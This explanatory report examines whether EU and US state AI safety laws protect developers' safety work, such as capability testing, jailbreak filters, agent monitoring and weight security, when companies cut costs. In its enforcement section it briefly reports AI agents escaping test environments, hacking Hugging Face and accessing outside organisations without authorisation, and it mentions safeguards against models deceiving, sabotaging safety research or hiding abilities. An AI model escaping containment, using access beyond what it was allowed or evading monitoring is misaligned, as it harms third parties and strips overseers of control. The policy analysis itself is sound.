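# Do AI safety laws protect safety work when AI companies cut costs?

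## Why a legal duty might protect safety work from budget cuts

AI developers work to keep their models from causing severe harm. Most of them began this work voluntarily, so they could also stop it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with safety mandates, which require the largest developers to do some of this work or to show that they have done it. If revenue or investment falls and companies cut spending, how well the mandates protect safety work will depend on which work they cover and what a company would lose by dropping it.

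### The kinds of safety work

Testing for dangerous capabilities checks, usually before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. At OpenAI, a team called Preparedness did this testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Anthropic's plan for complying with the California law covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

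Safeguards against misuse run while customers use a model. Anthropic built filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that, in the company's own early evaluation, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also used noticeably more computing power and refused some harmless requests, so this safeguard costs money every day it runs.

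Security work protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals to governments, argues that developers should defend their whole development environment against insiders as well as outside attackers, and test those defences regularly.

Incident response starts with noticing that something has gone wrong. Anthropic monitors the completed actions of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. The monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers receive the 50 or so most urgent, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

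The remaining work is research. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, for example by looking for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model produces a false statement. Alignment researchers study how to give a model the goals its developers intend. They might check whether a model that behaves well in tests also does so when nothing indicates that it is being tested.

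Each of these is a safety function, meaning a continuing activity with people and resources assigned to it. A function can continue after the team that performed it no longer exists. It is required work if the company needs it to comply with a law. Safety research that no law requires is optional research.

### What companies cut first

A company that has to save money looks for spending it can cut without losing sales or falling behind its rivals. The best measurements of how this affects research come from the 2008 financial crisis. In *Research and/or Development?*, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024) used US census surveys that separate research, which produces new knowledge, from development, which turns existing knowledge into products. They compared firms by how much long-term debt fell due in 2008 relative to their cash, because firms with a lot of debt falling due had to borrow when credit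 was scarce and expensive. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure lowered a firm's domestic R&D spending by 8%. Nearly all of the drop was in basic and applied research, and about two-thirds of it was labour cost. The firms' citation-weighted patents fell behind over the next three to five years, so they had not simply postponed the work for a year.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that firms held on to development partly because projects are costly to stop and restart, and partly because development kept them level with competitors. They found limited evidence that the pattern arose because research pays off late and uncertainly. In another version of the paper (2025), they report that development spending fell when firms with similar technology also had to refinance.

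This suggests that safety research at AI developers is vulnerable to cuts only partly because its payoff is distant. A developer that releases its next model late may lose customers to a competitor, while a year without interpretability research has no such visible consequence. The comparison is loose because the 2008 data cover firms of all kinds and do not identify safety research separately.

Safety work is also vulnerable to cuts when much of its benefit goes to others. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. Safety training by the provider reduces these losses for every agency, but the provider gains only what it can negotiate in access fees, so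 it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry's profits or for welfare. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the shortfall is probably larger because most of the people harmed would be neither the developer nor its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that managers probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, and cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority.

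Technology companies cut AI ethics teams in 2022 and 2023, before any of the AI safety laws took effect. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes these cuts, which came amid wider layoffs of more than 300,000 people. Microsoft removed its entire ethics and society team, Twitter its ethical AI team, Meta a Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen, and Amazon the ethical AI unit at its streaming service Twitch. Microsoft said it still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics, and Meta said most of its team had moved to product groups, so some of the work may have continued on a smaller scale. Saving money was not the only motive, since Microsoft executives told the ethics team that the company's leaders wanted OpenAI's technology in its products as fast as possible.

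AI developers ration computing power, or compute, as well as money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) treats safety research, capability research and serving paying customers as competing uses of the same chips, and notes that Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company cautions that the figure does not measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Dropping safety research would therefore free few chips. The larger saving would probably come from salaries, where firms also found most of their R&D savings in 2008.

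A temporary cut to safety research can do lasting damage. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates and reduces every later hazard, so research protects for longer if it is done earlier.

### The cost inequality

A simple inequality brings these pressures together. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits keeps a safety function if

*C* < *V* + *R* + (*p* × *F*) + *A*

Here *C* is the yearly cost of the function and *V* its private value to the company, for example in fewer failed launches. *R* is the reputation the company would expect to lose by dropping the function. The probability *p* is the chance that a regulator detects the breach and acts on it, and *F* is the penalty. *A* is the expected loss from being shut out of a market. Without a mandate, *p* × *F* and *A* are both zero.

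Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability-testing group costs a company $40 million a year. The group is worth $15 million in better launches, and dropping it would cost $5 million in reputation. If a mandate prohibited dropping the group, the regulator would have a 30% chance of catching a violation and fining the company $20 million, an expected fine of $6 million. A stronger mandate would add a 5% chance of losing $400 million in sales, an expected loss of $20 million.

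| Invented figures, $ million a year | No mandate | Fine only | Fine and market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private value (*V*) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reputation (*R*) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected fine (*p* × *F*) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected loss of sales (*A*) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total, against a cost of 40 | 20 | 26 | 46 |
| Outcome | cut | cut | kept |

Only the last column shows lock-in, where the mandate preserves a group the company would otherwise have cut. A fine alone, without the threat to sales, could also preserve the group, but at a 30% chance of detection it would have to exceed about $67 million. If the group had been worth $50 million to the company in its own right, the company would have kept it with or without a law.

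A company short of cash might cut the testing group even under the stronger mandate. Mezzanotti and Simcoe model a credit squeeze as a multiplier on the cost of research. If a dollar saved this year is worth $1.20 to the company, the group's $40 million cost is in effect $48 million, which is more than the $46 million that keeping the group is worth.

The company can also look for a cheaper way to comply. Suppose a $12 million version of the group would satisfy the law. The fine and the threat to sales, worth $26 million together, then protect only that $12 million. The other $28 million of work has to pay for itself out of private value and reputation, which are worth $20 million at most, so the company cuts it. The $12 million version easily survives the squeeze. A mandate therefore protects spending only up to the legal minimum, which may be well below what the company spent before.

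Some developers say they have aims beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That could raise *V* for safety work with no commercial return, though it is hard to tell from outside by how much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

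### The argument for lock-in

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California bill on powerful AI models, in September 2025. It argued that without the bill, competition could give developers "growing incentives to dial back" their safety work and what they publish about it (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic and other leading developers already published safety frameworks and test results. The bill would make these practices legal duties, so that no developer could gain an edge by dropping them.

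A legal duty could protect safety work in two ways. It would penalize a company for cutting the work, and it would bind the company's rivals too, making it less of a competitive handicap to keep the work. The second effect matters because Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that firms in 2008 protected whatever kept them level with competitors. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level also raises safety investment.

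*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak standard can lead to less safety investment than no standard would, because the companies that build an AI model and those that adapt it have different incentives. Tsoy does not find this effect, and says the difference arises because the earlier model treats costs more simply and leaves out competition and bargaining among the adapting companies. Neither theoretical model includes a downturn.

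Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since a law that codified its existing practice would cost it little. The premise of its argument is still plausible, and its later conduct somewhat supports it. Anthropic loosened a voluntary safety pledge under competitive pressure, according to the title of AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. But the argument concerns competition, and Anthropic made it while the industry was growing fast. A company running out of cash may cut safety work even when every rival has to keep it. The bill also mainly required disclosure, and by June 2026 Anthropic was telling governments that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

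### The argument that mandates squeeze out other research

A mandate could also harm the safety work it does not cover. In another invented example, a company spends $100 million on safety, with $40 million going to required work and $60 million to optional research. The company then cuts the safety budget by 30%. It cannot cut the required work, so the whole $30 million comes out of optional research, which falls by half. The larger the required share, the greater the percentage cut to optional research. If required work had taken up $70 million, the same cut would have eliminated the optional research.

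*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that licensing could impede useful safety research by burdening organisations with fewer resources, and says many of the same concerns apply to disclosure and auditing rules. That concern is about small organisations, though, and safety work would be squeezed out inside a large developer through a different mechanism.

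The strength of that mechanism depends first on what compliance costs. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a blog post, disputes an estimate that safety rules add only 1 to 2% to a developer's costs. The estimate compares about $25 million of testing with $25 billion of training runs. The post argues that the figure holds only if compliance stays strictly separate from a developer's other work. If the figure is nearly right, required work is too small to crowd out much else. Costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents, which would shrink the fixed part of the budget.

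The arithmetic also assumes that managers treat safety as a single budget, which they need not do. In Gan's model, extra safety compute comes from customers or capability research, and a company could meet its legal duties in the same way without cutting optional safety research. It is unclear whether managers short of cash would do so. Lock-in and squeezing out can also happen together. For example, a law could preserve a company's capability tests while its alignment researchers lose their jobs.

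### What a test would look like

No downturn across the AI industry has yet tested these laws. Forlini (2026) reported in October that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, with $131 billion on hand, and considers that a disappointing quarter. Commitments on this scale could make a later downturn harsher for staff, because a developer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and data centres cannot easily back out, and payroll may be easier to cut.

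The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from AI developers that reorganised for reasons other than cutting costs, and from companies in other industries that ran short of money while under legal duties. Four questions help to judge how far each case applies to AI companies that cut costs under safety laws.

How well a legal duty protects safety work depends on what the law requires, who can lower the requirement, and what happens to a company that ignores it. A duty to publish a document protects less than a duty to run a test, and a company can often meet either with fewer people than it employs. If the company writes its own safety framework and may rewrite it, it can lower the legal minimum when it cuts its budget. The duty affects the company's cost calculation only if a violation could be detected and lead to a penalty or loss of market access. A company can also keep every function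 the law names and still do far less safety research than before, by cutting work the law doesn't require.

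## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and covers many kinds of AI, from hiring software to chatbots. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, are in Article 55, which applies only to models with "systemic risk". Article 55 does not mention budgets or staff. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the largest Western developers have signed, partly fills that gap with commitments on people, time and computing power. These commitments come closer to a protected safety budget than anything in the Act, but they don't specify amounts.

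### Article 55's four duties

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to get the model to behave dangerously. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. It must also protect the model, and the buildings and machines that house it, with adequate cybersecurity.

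A systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to pose one if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed these duties would reach only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

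The threshold depends on the computation used to train a model, not on the developer's revenue or headcount, so a developer whose sales halve still has the same four duties for as long as it keeps the model on the EU market. Small and medium-sized companies get some relief, such as less detailed reports, but a frontier developer would have to shrink a great deal to qualify. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

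### How the Code turns the duties into tasks

Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after consulting more than 1,400 participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, the one that matters for safety budgets, explains how a developer can meet Article 55. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

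The Code formally adds nothing to the law; the European Commission describes it as a way for developers to show that they meet their existing duties. But when companies have signed the Code, the AI Office focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it, so its wording largely determines what they have to do.

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks. Before releasing a model, it carries out a full assessment, which always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It sends the AI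 Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for releasing the model. After the release, it monitors the model, reports incidents and keeps the weights secure.

The developer decides what counts as acceptable in its own framework, so it could relax its rules to save money. The Code makes that harder to do quietly, because each new version of the framework needs a changelog explaining what changed and why, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must also remain "state of the art", a standard that is higher than ordinary good practice and rises as the field improves. A developer that removed a test to save money would have to show the AI Office the change and defend the revised framework against that standard.

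### Signatories and outsiders

The European Commission's official web page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same four duties, but it has to prove by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Code may still be the standard in practice even for companies that don't sign. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, thinks the AI Office expects a developer either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers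 from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Meta would therefore need to show that its evaluations, risk assessments, incident reporting and security achieve roughly what the Code's tasks achieve. It has made no commitment under the Code about resources for this work. If Meta halved its testing staff, an official would have to argue from Article 55 alone that its evaluations were no longer good enough. If Google did the same, the official could also point to its written commitment to fund the work appropriately. It is unclear how much that commitment would add in court, because the Commission itself says the Code creates no new obligations. Signing is also voluntary, so a signatory under cost pressure could presumably withdraw and be in Meta's position, although the withdrawal would attract attention.

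### People, time and computing power

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires a signatory to assign responsibility for four jobs: overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. The Code also describes one arrangement that automatically counts as good enough, in which at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management and does not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development.

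A company can choose a different arrangement if it can argue that this suits its structure and risks. A developer that saved a salary by giving the risk officer's job to its head of research would not automatically breach the Code, but it would lose the presumption in its favour and have to justify the merger. Measure 8.1 protects a senior post and its independence but does not set the number of staff who should work under it.

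Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of human, financial and computing resources, and of access to information and knowledge, to the people with these responsibilities. The resources must be "appropriate" for the systemic risks, and the Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing those risks. Because this standard depends on the risk, a fall in revenue does not justify a cut. But the Code does not protect last year's budget either, because a company can argue that it had been spending more than the risk required.

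Appendix 3.4 is more concrete, though it covers only the teams that run the evaluations for a full assessment. These teams need technical skill and knowledge of the relevant field, such as virology or computer security. The Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, a published or widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field as signs of this expertise. The teams also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, enough staff, and enough engineering support to catch software faults that make a model look weaker than it is. They must have time to design, run and analyse the tests, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods.

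A small team might be enough to meet that example, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer releases two models a year, each more capable than the last, and five evaluators spend 20 business days on each of the four listed risks for each model. That takes 2 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 800 working days, less than four people's work for a year. Real evaluations may take much longer, and the state-of-the-art standard raises the requirement. Even so, a developer with 60 evaluators could not rely on the 20-day example to protect most of them.

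### Showing that a cut went too far

Suppose this developer dismisses 35 of its 60 evaluators. The AI Office would probably find out from the company's own paperwork, with some delay. Under the Code, a Model Report must describe the access and other resources the company gave its internal evaluation teams and outside evaluators. An official could compare the newest report with the previous one and ask for the company's records of key decisions in its risk management, which should include the decision to cut. Any of the 35 could also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

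Figures showing a cut in safety staff or spending would not alone settle whether a developer had breached the Code. The Code sets no staffing ratio or minimum share of spending, and it does not compare one year's resources with the last. The developer could also answer that AI agents now run most of the tests, or that the old team was larger than the risk required. An official would have to connect the cut to some failing in the safety work.

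Some failings would be easy to document. The company might have nobody left who understands biology, although it still has to evaluate biological risks. Tests that used to take 25 days might now take five. The remaining staff might have stopped repeating tests or checking the results for software faults.

The best evidence would be a dangerous capability that the developer's tests missed and someone else's tests found. Outside evaluators might find it, and so might the AI Office, because Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code, including more access than the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would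 reveal what the evaluators are doing.

A cut that makes safety work slower or less thorough without leaving such evidence would be much harder to challenge. The Code does not require a separate testing team, so a reorganisation like the disputed one at OpenAI would not in itself breach the Code.

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, so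 the office probably cannot run many evaluations of its own at once.

### A developer that stops releasing better models

The amount of required work also depends on what a developer releases. Suppose a signatory runs short of money and stops training more capable models. It keeps selling its flagship model unchanged in the EU and releases two smaller versions that cost less to run.

| Task under the Code | While the developer releases better models | After it stops |
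|---|---|---|
| Full assessment before release | New tests for each model | Smaller versions reuse much of the flagship's assessment |
| Outside evaluation before release | Normally required | Smaller versions exempt |
| Updated report on the most capable models | At least every six months | Only if circumstances change |
| Monitoring of models on the market | Continuous | Continuous |
| Serious incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days |
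| Framework assessment | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Security of the weights | Continuous | Continuous, until a downloadable model is more capable |

Monitoring lasts until the company takes the model off the market. The company has some freedom to make monitoring cheaper, because the methods the Code lists, such as user feedback, rewards for finding faults and searches of public forums, are only examples.

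The incident deadlines leave less room for cuts. A developer has two days to report after it learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. It must also send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Even when it is cutting costs, the developer needs people who can investigate an incident at short notice.

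At least once a year, the developer also has to assess its framework, checking whether its procedures still suit the risks and whether it has followed them. It has to record any lapses and the reasons for them, so the assessment should show if budget cuts led it to skip tests.

Testing before release shrinks most, because of an exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. A company can use its flagship as the point of comparison if the flagship has itself been through a full assessment, the company judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A smaller version then qualifies if it scores no higher than the flagship, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of dangerous capabilities. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk.

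The developer of a qualifying version does not need an outside evaluation before release, and it does not have to give independent evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. It can also reuse any parts of the flagship's assessment that are still valid. A company short of money is likely to release this sort of cheaper version, so the exemption could cover many of the models released in a downturn.

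A signatory must normally update the report on each of its most capable models every six months, but not if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. It is also exempt if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the existing model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. The unchanged flagship would therefore need no regular report. If the company kept improving it with further training, or connected it to new tools, the reports would continue, and each would require a full assessment.

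The developer might have to reassess the flagship if another company's similar model caused a serious incident or if evaluation methods improved markedly. If the flagship no longer qualified as a safe point of comparison, the developer would have six months to find another or do all the work it had skipped for the smaller versions. Because it had dismissed its evaluators, it would need to rebuild the team or hire outsiders in that time.

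Security work could shrink as well. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. A developer that stopped improving its models would eventually be exempt if others kept releasing better ones for download.

These reductions make sense as risk regulation, since a company that releases nothing more capable creates fewer new dangers. But if a downturn halted frontier training, the Code would do little for capability testers and more for the people who monitor models and handle incidents. AI developers might instead keep releasing better models when money is short and cut elsewhere, much as firms protected development in 2008. Each release would still need a full assessment, and the company could not lawfully launch the model in the EU without people to do it.

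### What a breach could cost

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission can fine developers for breaching Article 55, withholding information or refusing access to a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the power to impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026.

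A fine that large changes the cost inequality even if it is unlikely. Without a mandate, the hypothetical testing group from earlier falls $20 million a year short of paying for itself. Avoiding a 1.4% annual chance of a $1.5 billion fine would cover that shortfall. But the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so an underfunded testing team would probably not attract the maximum. If the company expected a $50 million fine, the annual chance would have to be over 40% to cover the shortfall.

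The timing of fines may further weaken the deterrent. The European Commission's procedural rules allow it to impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends, and any investigation interrupts that period. A company is therefore unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting, but managers who are unsure whether they can pay salaries next year may give little weight to a penalty several years away.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market. In September 2026, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier was asked about that summer's incidents with AI agents and said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In urgent cases, it can act before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminarily found a breach and sees a risk of serious harm.

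Losing the market could cost more than the fine. If a developer earned $10 billion of its $50 billion revenue in the EU (again an invented figure), losing two months of those sales would cost it about $1.7 billion. The threat of losing the market is most credible when a model looks dangerous, so it gives a developer a strong reason to keep the tests and safeguards that prevent this. Barring a model from the market would be an implausible response to a staff cut with no visible effect on the model.

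### Enforcement since August 2026

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that on 2 August the AI Office gained the power to demand documents and information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The office also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on other developers' models, and tips from whistleblowers.

It first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said they addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how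 models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The answers to these questions could become useful in a downturn. They describe safety practices in 2026, when money was plentiful, so the AI Office can compare them with what the same companies tell it in a leaner year.

Two incidents in the summer led to further questions. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews.

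By late November the AI Office had asked both companies about every case in which a model broke out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk notes. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

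The companies may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this exemption covers the testing incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. But Article 55 explicitly includes risks from developing a model, and signatories to the Code have agreed to manage risks during development as well as after release. If the lawyers are right, containing models during internal tests is partly optional, and a developer could cut that work without breaking the law.

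None of the questions that have become public is about a cut in staff or spending. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and the break-in made headlines. But a company can halve its testing team without anyone outside noticing, so the AI Office's quick response to the incidents is weak evidence of how it would handle a company's budget cuts.

The two cases could still strengthen protection at the companies involved. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen a closed case. OpenAI or Anthropic could, for example, commit to a minimum amount of testing before each release or a minimum number of people monitoring its agents, where the Code requires only what is "appropriate".

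## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It has no equivalent of the EU code's commitment to "appropriate" resources for safety work. New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, but both require faster incident reports, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit. These laws mainly hold a company to its own written commitments, which it may rewrite when it needs to cut costs.

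### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of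 its developer or user.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of the company's own use of its models. The framework must also describe "internal governance practices" to make sure the company does all this, which is the closest the law comes to addressing staffing.

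The company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report summarises the risk assessments the company made under its framework, their results, and to what extent outside evaluators took part.

Companies use some of their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them at all. SB 53 therefore also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish such assessments.

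A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

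This protection could matter in layoffs. An evaluator might lose her job after reporting that her company has stopped running a test it promised. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A company that closed her whole team could probably prove this, but one that dismissed only her would find it harder. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, so a developer that replaces its testing staff with contractors has fewer people who can safely report a problem.

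### A standard the developer writes itself

SB 53 lets each developer decide in its framework which tests to run, how long they should take and how much risk is too much, then requires the developer to follow that framework. A company that promises six weeks of outside testing before every release must provide it, but a promise to test "as appropriate" commits the company to very little.

The developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no standard for the justification and does not forbid weakening the framework.

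A company that wants to save money by cutting safety work promised in its framework therefore has to change the framework first. Suppose the framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks. The company would break the law if it cancelled the experts' contract and released a model without their tests, but not if it had first made outside testing optional in the framework. Because it has 30 days to publish the change, it could release a model under the weaker rule before anyone outside the company knows the rule has changed.

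The revised framework must still cover all ten subjects, so the company cannot simply delete its section on outside assessors, though it is unclear whether stating that it relies on its own staff would be enough. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that dropped a test to save money would take a legal risk if it justified the change by claiming to have found a better method. Critics, customers and investors can compare the old and new versions. A developer that sells in the EU must also satisfy the AI Office, unless it keeps separate documents for separate laws.

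A binding framework might even lead developers to promise less. Every specific commitment is one more thing a company can fail to do, and a company that expects lean years has a reason to write in general terms now. (It can still publish a more ambitious voluntary policy alongside the binding document, as Anthropic does.)

The first prominent allegation of a breach depended on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place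 before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

The allegation has not led to any publicly known penalty. The case suggests that a developer can easily defend itself if its framework is ambiguous, particularly if it can explain the framework's meaning in the document that announces the release. SB 53's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith covers only statements, so a company that clearly failed to follow its framework could not rely on it.

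### Which duties continue in a downturn

Some duties under SB 53 follow the calendar, and others depend on what the company releases or how much it earns.

| Duty under SB 53 | When it applies | If the company stops releasing frontier models | If yearly revenue falls to $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the framework | Continuously | Continues | Ends |
| Review the framework | At least yearly | Continues | Ends |
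| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months by default | Continues | Ends |
| Run an anonymous channel for safety staff | Continuously | Continues | Ends |
| Publish risk assessments | With each new or substantially modified frontier model | Stops | Ends, except for basic product information |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Continues | Continues, without a penalty under SB 53 |
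| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff | Continuously | Continues | Continues |

The duty most likely to give capability testers work stops when a developer stops releasing models. As under the EU code, a developer that sold the same flagship model for two years would have much less testing to do. It would still have to keep any promise in its framework to retest old models, but it could amend that promise.

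Cheaper models may not need a transparency report. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation used to make it, so a small model trained from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations is not one. A compressed version of the flagship is harder to classify, because the count includes computation used to modify an earlier model. The company also has some discretion over which updates count as substantial modifications, since the law requires it to explain in its framework how it decides this.

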